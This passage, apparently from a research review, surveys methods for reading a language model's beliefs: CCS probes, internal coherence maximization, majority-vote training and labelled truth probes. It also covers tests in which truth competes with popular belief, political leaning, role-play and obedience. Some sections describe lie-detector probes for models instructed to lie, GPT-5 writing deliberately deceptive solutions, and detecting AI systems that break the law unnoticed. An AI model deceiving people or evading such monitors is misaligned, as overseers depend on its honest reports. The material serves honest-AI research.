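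If the rule of negation leaves several candidates, Burns suggests in his post listing them by finding one feature with a low loss, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeating until no more turn up. He expects that one to three bits of information would then be enough to pick out what the model believes from among two to eight candidates. He thinks that needing even ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

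Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, fitted 20 CCS probes one after another, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first two probes were right on 92 and 91 percent of questions, and average accuracy decreased only slightly over all 20. Combinations of the probes often worked well too. Roger concluded that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, one for each direction that a combination could include or leave out.

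Burns replied in the discussion of Roger's post that many different directions can correspond to the same feature. Suppose that 20 activations each equal +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, apart from a little noise. Each activation alone makes an accurate probe, and the 20 directions are at right angles to one another, but all the probes measure the same property. The accuracies support this reply, since two probes that are right on 92 and 91 percent of questions can disagree on at most 17 percent of them. Roger also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance.

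However, these results don't show that the one feature is truth. Roger used questions with known answers, on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 percent accuracy. On such questions truth and popular belief almost always match, so neither Roger's count of directions nor Burns's reply shows which of the two the feature represents.

Roger also found that probes with random weights, which had learned nothing, averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing the better of two labellings explains little of this accuracy, since on 400 test questions it would raise pure guessing only to about 52 percent. The random probes did well because information about the answers was spread over many directions in the activations. CCS was still much better, and Burns noted that going from 75 to 95 percent removes four fifths of the errors. But on new questions the loss of CCS probes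 was sometimes higher than 0.2, which a probe can achieve by giving every text a probability of 0.4. These CCS probes had good accuracy but were not very consistent about negation.

### How many groups' beliefs does a model represent?

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few candidates. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs can be about as consistent as the truth, so each could satisfy the rule of negation.

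Burns anticipated part of this objection. A model could represent whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement, but this would be of little use on a random question that doesn't mention him. A search over many questions could mistake beliefs for truth only if the model represents them *consistently*, whatever the question. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with Alice do not refute this argument, because the prompt introduced her.

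The formula for the saving from Ravfogel and colleagues' truth bit gives a rough idea of which groups might qualify. If we replace the share of true texts with the share of texts that a group writes, the formula gives the most that a model can save by knowing whether the group wrote a text. This limit is 0.72 bits per text for a group that writes one text in five, but about 0.0015 for one that writes one in 10,000, so training puts much less pressure on a model to track the smaller group's beliefs on every question. This favours Burns on small sects and individual celebrities, and Farquhar and colleagues on large political or religious groups and on popular belief itself. Researchers would still have to measure how large models actually divide up their activations, which the limit doesn't show.

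A short list of candidate features would help only if someone could identify which one represents the model's own belief. Burns, following an idea of Beth Barnes, suggests testing the features on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. On these questions, the feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 100 percent.

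CCS is poorly suited to this comparison. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, its loss pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 regardless of the model's confidence. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001. Researchers would need a probe whose probabilities reflect the model's confidence.

Even with such a probe, the proposal separates knowledge from ignorance better than it separates knowledge from error. Astrologers might still be confident about a question that no human can answer, so a feature for their beliefs would pass the test. In 1950, the feature for human opinion would have confidently put the number of human chromosomes at 48 rather than being undecided, and a model that had worked out the correct number would have been confident of 46.

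## Unsupervised methods tested against rival features

Contrast-consistent search requires only that a claim and its negation get opposite answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add the more demanding condition that a model should be able to predict each answer from all the others. Their algorithm, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), labels a list of claims true or false and scores all the labels together, without using activations.

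### Scoring a whole set of labels

ICM uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. To score one label, the algorithm shows the model all the other claims with their labels, then the claim in question, and records the probability that the model gives to the label. Adding up the logarithms gives

predictability = Σ log *P*(label *i* | claim *i*, all the other labelled claims).

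This sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness. It is also high when every label is "true", which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of contradictions, *I*:

score = *α* × predictability − *I*.

Their rules for contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to the same mathematical problem can't both be correct. They illustrate the score with four claims:

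1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check other code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and *α* is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start with. Their formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

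| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | *α* × predictability | *I* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.20 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The second row is the first with its labels swapped. Contrast-consistent search can't distinguish the two, but ICM can, because the model has learned from text how people use words like "true" and "harmless". The last row scores best despite its contradictions because the penalty for them is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also removes them directly.

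Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long for a realistic list, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly draws a claim, gives it the label that is most probable under the model, and repairs any contradiction this creates. The search keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from a poor set of labels, but it does so less often as it goes on. With the published settings, the chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 is about 61 percent at the first step and 2 percent at the thousandth.

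Suppose the search on the four claims starts with claim 1 wrongly labelled true. It draws claim 4 and then claim 2, and the model labels both true. Claims 1 and 2 now contradict each other, so the search compares labelling only claim 1 true with labelling only claim 2 true. The second option fits better with the label of claim 4, so the search changes claim 1 to false. Claim 3 then gets the label "false". Wen and colleagues found that starting with only wrong labels lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately.

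### Results on standard benchmarks

Wen and colleagues labelled training examples with ICM, used them to train or prompt Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and tested the models on new examples. The tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca), and pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Accuracy is in percent:

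| Task | ICM labels | Human or correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) | 53.0 |
| Blog authors | 79.7 | 80.5 (correct) | not tested |

The blog task is the clearest case of a method without labels doing better than people, because five human annotators were right only 60 percent of the time. The Alpaca answer key, however, is a majority vote of four people, so ICM did better than labels from single annotators only at predicting what most annotators would choose.

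Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, a program that grades a chatbot's answers during training. On average, a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained with this reward model matched a version trained with human labels. The ICM version scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and in each pair they counted the poem that mentions the sun as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. They conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts already salient to the model.

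### How much did coherence contribute?

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to shared error, but the correct labels may have helped ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency rule for this benchmark allows two answers to a question to share a label only if their correct labels match. Suppose five answers each name a different city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital, and all five are wrong. The rule forces them to have the same label. Five different cities can't all be the largest, so the correct labelling, "all false", looks more coherent than "all true".

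Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods come close to ICM on these benchmarks. On GSM8K and Alpaca, they let the model label the training examples without any help, corrected the contradictions, and trained it on the resulting labels. This nearly matched training on a similar number of correct labels. On Alpaca, even giving the model one example with a random label brought its accuracy within a percentage point of what it reached with several correctly labelled examples. High scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that mutual predictability is what identifies the truth.

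Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Only someone with the correct answers would have known to stop the search when accuracy peaked.

### A coherent set of labels can be false

Whether correct labels are more predictable than popular ones depends on whether the model predicts experts' answers better than popular belief. Suppose a list contains 100 claims, 20 of them popular misconceptions. If the labels follow popular belief and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, their predictability is 100 × log 0.95, or −5.1. If the labels are correct, the corrected misconceptions may indicate to the model that an expert wrote the labels. If it predicts experts' answers well enough to give each label a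 probability of 0.98, predictability rises to −2.0. If it can manage only 0.90, predictability is −10.5, and the popular labels are more predictable than the correct ones.

The same kind of score can also help a model capture a group's opinions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to opinion surveys. On two survey benchmarks, ICM's labels gave results about eight points better than labels that were equally accurate but less coherent.

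*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. ICM's score is similar, except that the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only from the earlier ones.

In their example, 30 percent of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one. The other 70 percent are split equally among the four ways of pairing mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise gets 30 percent of the vote for each food, against 35 percent for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most common pair, at 30 percent, while each other pair gets 17.5 percent. Maximising coherence can therefore favour a minority whose answers go together,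 whether they are experts or a sect with a consistent set of false beliefs.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution that the correct answers come from. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation to that distribution. They answer the objection that coherence might favour a conspiracy theory by arguing that most false but coherent sets of answers contradict the training text and so get low scores. They leave open whether this singles out one set.

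This is a reasonable reply about a conspiracy theory that most text contradicts, but it doesn't help with an error that most text repeats. A model trained on what people wrote approximates the distribution of people's answers, so the theorem's guarantee of accuracy becomes a guarantee of agreement with those answers. Qiu and colleagues also warn that maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the most accurate in practice.

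In one of their experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and solutions meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. But honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. This is encouraging, because such a small model could hardly have checked the mathematics. However, GPT-5 probably made up a different error for each problem, and Krestnikov's experiments with false rules suggest that errors that followed a single rule could have been as coherent as the truth.

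### A professor, extra punctuation and political leaning

Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on data in which another property competes with truth. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM. In bootstrapping, the model's answers from one round become the labelled examples in its prompt for the next. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that it is about as accurate as ICM and takes much less compute. Canavan and colleagues also tested probes fitted by contrast-consistent search and by PCA.

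Their first task used GSM8K problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution:

| Added feature | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this solution's answer | more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
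| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | less than 5 points for most methods |
| Past or future tense instead of present | less than 2 points for most methods |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most disruptive of the three distractions because it is the most salient. It is also the only one that is testimony. In ordinary text, a professor's answer to a school problem is usually right, so there is some reason for a model to rely on it. Here the professor was right only half the time, but the model could detect this only by solving the problems itself. The clustering fix that Laurito and colleagues had proposed for such distractions made little difference.

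A second dataset, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

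Part of the problem may be that a model with 8 billion parameters lacks the information to tell whether many of these statements are correct. But that alone would scatter the answers, not sort them by political leaning. The same thing happened with comments from news sites, where the model was surely capable of identifying both toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

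Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct solutions in the training set. If every solution is correct, all the "true" texts are true, so normalisation should remove information about truth along with the wording. The probes did get much worse in that case. But when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as on a balanced set, although the same argument predicts that they would fail.

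### Confident answers to political questions

Some questions have no true answer that a model could find, and a good method should score them near the middle of its scale. Canavan and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by mixing GSM8K solutions with political claims about what people or governments ought to do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms.

They measured confidence by how widely a method spreads its scores. Let *G* be the scores on mathematics and *P* the scores on politics. If half of a mixture *X* comes from each, the relative confidence on mathematics is

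½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*).

This measure is 1 if every political claim gets the same score, equal to the average for mathematics, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. No method without labels for these tasks reached 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a value below 0.6 means that the scores for political claims were spread more than four fifths as widely as those for mathematics. Some of the same methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80 percent of the time, so doing well on the mathematics did not guarantee sensible confidence.

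A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports two failures. Some methods learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapping ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, so it applied the same labels to a coherent opinion as it did to arithmetic.

### Ensembles and easy examples

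One of two remedies Canavan and colleagues tried was to combine up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track truth. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the rest of the group or by accuracy on easy labelled examples. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but still tracked toxicity on the news comments.

The other remedy was *easy-to-hard* training, in which the researcher fits a probe to easy claims whose truth is known and hopes that it also works on hard ones. For the easy claims, Canavan and colleagues used statements that one number is larger than another, sometimes adding the contrast-consistent search loss on the hard claims. This helped in some tests, but these probes also followed political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on the news comments.

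Such labels might not be enough. Statements about the sizes of numbers are neither left-wing nor right-wing, so training a probe on them doesn't make it ignore political leaning. They also include no popular misconceptions, so they can't separate truth from popular belief.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower problem in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. A probe that works when the question is "Is this response safe?" can fail when the question is "Is this response unsafe?" Jang and colleagues gave a model the same inputs with different instructions, found the directions in which its activations changed, and removed them from the probe. On the reversed safety question, the probability that the probe ranked a safe response above an unsafe one rose from 0.48 to 0.89. Finding these directions required no labels, though fitting the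 probe did. The method can't remove popular belief from a probe, because what people believe about a claim stays the same when the instructions change.

### What the tests could not cover

Canavan and colleagues' results make the unsupervised probes look better than they would without labels, because two steps relied on known answers. The researchers used those answers to resolve the label swap, as Burns and colleagues had, and they read activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on the unaltered problems, which can't be identified without labels.

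In other respects, the tests may understate how well the methods would work today. The Llama models date from 2024, are much weaker than current ones, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that solved the mathematics problem first would have less reason to rely on the professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, or methods that train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. They also did not test a false belief that nearly everyone shares, which would be harder to detect than one professor's opinion.

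### Training on the majority's answer

Other recent work has a model answer the same question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that this drives the model towards always giving its initial majority answer. If it first answers 48 in 60 percent of its attempts and 46 in the rest, it will end up answering 48 every time. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each round of training makes it more likely, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions.

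Comparing the reasoning behind the answers can sometimes overturn the majority. In *CoRE* (2026), a group of *n* correct answers beats a larger group of *m* wrong ones if

*c*(correct) > *c*(wrong) × (*m* − 1)/(*n* − 1),

where *c* measures how closely the answers in a group match one another, including in their reasoning. Five correct answers can beat nine wrong ones if they match more than twice as closely. The condition works equally well with the words "correct" and "wrong" exchanged, so it helps only if true answers tend to have more closely matching reasoning than false ones.

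Training on more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a habit affecting all of a model's answers, such as a preference for one value, is rewarded on every problem, while what the model has learned about one problem is rewarded only on that problem. In the paper's experiments, removing the shared habit prevented training from collapsing, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse was more severe with larger training sets, although the paper also identifies conditions under which extra data protects against it. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

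### Failures that nobody would notice

Unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, but without them nobody can measure the methods' accuracy. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method tracked a property other than truth, its answers could still be confident and consistent, and the mistake might stay hidden until it caused serious harm.

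Even small decisions about how to run a method can depend on knowing the correct answers. When Qiu and colleagues used coherence to improve a small model's answers to mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 25 to 36 percent over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 46 percent, but only someone who knew the answers could have identified it. They advise stopping early if accuracy starts to fall, which requires some way of measuring accuracy.

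Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on data with known answers that contain the difficulties expected in real use, but warn that a real task may have difficulties the tests miss. In the discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues' post, a reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that passed the tests. The reply was that a method that solved 90 percent of the problem, including on new tests built by other people, could still be valuable where a partial solution helps.

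Such tests are also limited to shared errors that somebody has already corrected, such as the old count of 48 human chromosomes, and a current model has probably been trained on the corrections. A method might pass by finding the corrected answer in the model and still repeat errors that no text has corrected.

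## Labelled probes tested on roles, past beliefs and fiction

Researchers who know whether some statements are true can fit a probe to those labelled statements, which avoids two problems of the unsupervised methods. The labels show which group of statements is true, so the probe can't swap true and false. They also rule out any property that doesn't match truth on the labelled statements. For example, if some true statements contain the word "not" and some false ones don't, a probe for negation will fit the labels badly.

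Such labels are anchors if someone has checked the claims without relying on testimony alone. Anyone can work out a sum, and a navigator can measure whether a city lies north of the equator. But researchers copy many labels from reference works and rely on somebody else having checked them, so the labels are limited by human knowledge. Suppose a biologist in 1950 had labelled 1,600 statements correctly, except for marking "human cells have 48 chromosomes" as true. A perfect truth probe would match 1,599 of the labels, while a perfect probe for what biologists accepted would match all 1,600.

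What people know may also differ from what a model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo as an example. A map shows that this is false, but if a model has learned nothing about Bissau, the label "false" doesn't describe anything in its activations.

A common measure of a probe is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always gets the order wrong. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, four kinds of labelled probe scored 1.0 on statements about animals when they read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored only 0.50 to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the model's learned values with random ones, so the probes had detected something the model acquired in training. Probes fitted to positive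 statements failed on the corresponding negations in all six topics tested when they read the older and weaker Llama-2-7B, but beat chance in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trouble with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann found may therefore have come partly from the model they used.

### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

A well-trained model usually answers easy questions correctly, so a probe that fits the labels might detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated these two possibilities by training models to make mistakes. They trained each of eight open models on twelve sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For Bob, the models learned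 to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high, such as 22 + 59 = 91, and to treat the largest city in a region as its capital.

Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. Probes in the middle layers mostly still indicated the correct answer, even though the model itself gave Bob's answer. Probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead.

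The most demanding test resembles the situation of developers who can check only easy answers. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best of these probes had a ranking score of 0.79. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 and one fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best transferred probe was about three quarters of the way between those two scores.

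This was early evidence that a model can keep a record of the correct answer while its output follows someone else's error. But the model learned Bob's errors through light additional training, after it had already learned from ordinary text, and the errors followed simple artificial rules. If the original training text had consistently contained an error, the model might not have had a separate record of the correct answer. The hard questions were also hard only relative to the others, because they involved bigger numbers or smaller towns. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have had no correct answers to score the probes against.

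### What Darwin's age believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses errors that many people once shared, and that have since been corrected, to test whether a truth probe follows the beliefs of a past age. Its 15 roles are ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types of people, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each role, Claude wrote 120 false statements that people of the time would have accepted and 120 false statements on similar topics that they would have rejected. One of the accepted statements for Darwin, whose role is set in 1882, is that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

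The researchers fitted a truth probe to 800 true and 800 false ordinary statements, mostly using Llama 3.3. It gave these average readings, where a higher number means "more true":

| Accepted in the role's age? | Accepted today? | True? | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | +0.41 |
| yes | no | no | −1.10 |
| no | no | no | −0.97 |

The probe grouped the period's mistakes with the other falsehoods, whereas a probe for what people believed at the time would have given the first two rows similar readings. The researchers also tried truths that the period rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. Before the model was given a role, the readings for these truths averaged 0.24 lower than those for truths the period accepted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe therefore distinguishes truth from what people believed in 1882.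 However, the columns for "accepted today" and "true" are identical, so the readings fit a probe for present-day opinion equally well.

A second probe, fitted to separate falsehoods that people of the age believed from those they rejected, was 95.2 percent accurate. The activations therefore also contain information about what people of an age believed. This probe's direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, where 0 would be an exact right angle.

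The right angle is weaker evidence than the readings in the table. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions chosen at random are nearly at right angles. Two probes at right angles can also measure the same property if the activations they read rise and fall together, as Burns pointed out in his reply to Roger. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version of the cosine that takes this into account, and finds that it predicts almost perfectly how well a truth probe will work on a new kind of statement.

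The researchers then had the model play the roles and measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the probe's average reading for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. Training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the reading for the era's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while the reading for truths accepted in that era was 0.86. A longer procedure called Open Character Training raised the reading for the mistaken beliefs by 0.12. The probe registered a larger change when the researchers trained the model on bad medical advice, which made it express harmful views on many subjects. The reading for falsehoods that denied or praised historical atrocities then rose by 0.28.

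The model's behaviour partly matched these readings. When the researchers asked Llama if it was sure after the short training, it defended the era's mistaken beliefs only 14 percent of the time, but defended truths accepted in that era 65 percent of the time. After Open Character Training, it defended the mistaken beliefs 62 percent of the time, about as often as the model trained on bad medical advice defended its falsehoods, although the probe readings had moved much less.

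According to the study, the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, since the false statements people believed in a past age sound plausible. One of the study's controls gives some support to this concern. On Llama, putting 32 facts about a person's life in the prompt lowered the probe's readings for all kinds of statement, but lowered them less for the mistaken beliefs of that person's time than for falsehoods people then rejected. The difference was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale, compared with 0.67 when the facts were about other people in the study and about 0.35 when they were neutral facts from an encyclopaedia. More than a third of the effect therefore appeared without any role, as would be expected if any long prompt lowered the readings less for plausible falsehoods. On the smaller Qwen model, only facts about the right person had a positive effect.

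The paper responds to the worry that its truth probe tracks plausibility by citing the right angle between the probe's direction and the direction for "accepted in that age". But a claim can be plausible to a modern reader without having been accepted in 1882, so the angle can't show whether the probe also responds to plausibility.

### Truth or obedience?

A probe can also pick up whatever its true training examples have in common besides truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a series of tests for this on eight earlier probes for truth or lying. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

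They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's *default belief*, even if it suits the character. The default belief is the answer the model gives consistently as an ordinary helpful assistant with no reason to lie. To establish it, they sampled five answers to each question and dropped the questions the assistant got wrong. The model therefore probably has the knowledge it contradicts, which is less certain in other tests. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. But dropping the questions the assistant got wrong also makes default belief and truth identical on all 1,486 remaining questions, so the results can't show which of the two a probe follows.

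In the first test, each false answer followed the character's prompt and each correct answer followed an ordinary assistant's prompt. A probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both answers followed the character's prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]". These are the ranking scores on Llama 3.3 for four of the earlier probes and the new one:

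| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of fact in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
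| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Two probes failed the second test. In their training examples, the instruction to be honest or dishonest was enough to predict the label, so the probes could fit the labels without detecting whether an answer was true. On the third test, every earlier probe did worse than chance on Llama, except one that tended to give reversed readings throughout. The probes had apparently also learned to detect whether an answer does what the prompt asks, which a true answer usually does.

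Another test used a character whose belief differs from the truth. The model was asked to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and was told that its answer need not agree with her. On Llama, four of the earlier probes ranked 42 above 13 almost every time, and the probe in the first row of the table scored 0.79. On Google's Gemma 3, a probe fitted to the same statements scored 0, which means it ranked Nora's belief above the truth every time. The same labels can therefore produce a probe that roughly tracks truth in one model and a probe that tracks the character's belief in another.

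Von Klinski and colleagues improved the result by adding training questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model then assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to the wrong answer, but the label still marked "Yes" as true. To match the labels on these examples, the probe has to use something other than whether an answer follows the instruction or how likely the model is to give it.

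The perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, since the new examples were designed to separate truth from obedience. The role-play scores are more informative because the training data contained no characters. The new probe was the only one that never scored below 0.90 under role-play on any of the three models. But on Gemma 3, three earlier probes beat it when the prompts differed, and a fourth did when the prompt was the same. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests designed to reveal such confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

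### Towns that don't exist

Most truth probes sort every statement into true or false, but a model may have learned nothing that bears on a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a third class, "neither". A statement is true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, false if what the model has learned supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, and on statements about invented things, such as the claim that the city of Staakess is in Marbate.

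Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the invented statements as one or the other, even with a procedure that let them abstain. A probe trained on all three classes did much better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, though they would be if the model placed every statement on a single line from false to true. A low reading on a two-way probe may therefore mean that the model has learned that a claim is false, or only that it has learned nothing to support it.

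But invented names are also unfamiliar, so the third class might partly be a class of strange words. To separate invention from unfamiliarity, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They estimated familiarity from the probabilities that 21 models gave to the words. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false ones, then fiction, then inventions. A probe that detected only familiarity would therefore probably still separate true statements from false ones better than chance.

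Dies and colleagues then put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and measured the share of true statements that a model stopped accepting. For the locations of cities, the median was 27 percent after fictional statements and just over 50 percent after invented ones. They also refitted a truth probe with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true. This changed the probe's output for fewer than 8 percent of the true statements it had classified as true, and for fewer than 2 percent of those about cities.

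The probe test changed the labels but used the same activations as before, recorded without the 100 statements in the prompt. It shows that relabelling some odd statements hardly moves the boundary around the true ones. Because it didn't test what a misleading prompt does to the activations, it doesn't establish that the model's internal record of truth stays the same when its answers change.

Familiar fiction was the hardest case for the probe of von Klinski and colleagues, although it unsettled the models' answers less than inventions did. When both answers came after the character's prompt, the probe's ranking scores on Llama were 0.98 or higher for all five historical characters, but only 0.89 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and for a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*. The researchers suggest that facts about these worlds may be entangled with facts about the real world,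 because the worlds are consistent and the training text describes them at length. A common misconception could be harder still, because people write about it without any sign that it belongs to a story.

### Asking what someone believes

Researchers have also tested whether models keep belief and fact apart in their answers. Suzgun and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). Models released since May 2024 judged plain statements correctly about 91 percent of the time. But when a user stated a belief beginning "I believe that", these models were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge it if it was false, and often corrected the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy fell by only 1.6 percent.

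In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models and found that the failure depends heavily on wording. They used prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. The models were right 28 percentage points more often when X was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember" in place of "believe", the gap grew to 50 points, but with "seriously doubt" the models were right 14 points more often when X was false.

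The models often went wrong by checking whether the claim was true, when the question was about the user's belief. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43 percent of the answers did this. On false claims, these answers were right 25 percent of the time and the others 76 percent. For four ways of stating a belief, telling the models not to check the facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 percent, and telling them to check lowered it to 37 percent. So the models could usually report the user's belief once it was clear that the question was about that.

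In these mistakes, the models answered a question about belief as though it were a question about fact. A model that confused truth with the user's opinion would be expected to do the reverse. Together with the high accuracy on other people's beliefs, this pattern of mistakes suggests that current models can distinguish whether a claim is true from whether a particular person believes it. But the tests use claims with well-established answers, so a model that called a claim false because experts reject it would score just as well.

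### If the experts are wrong

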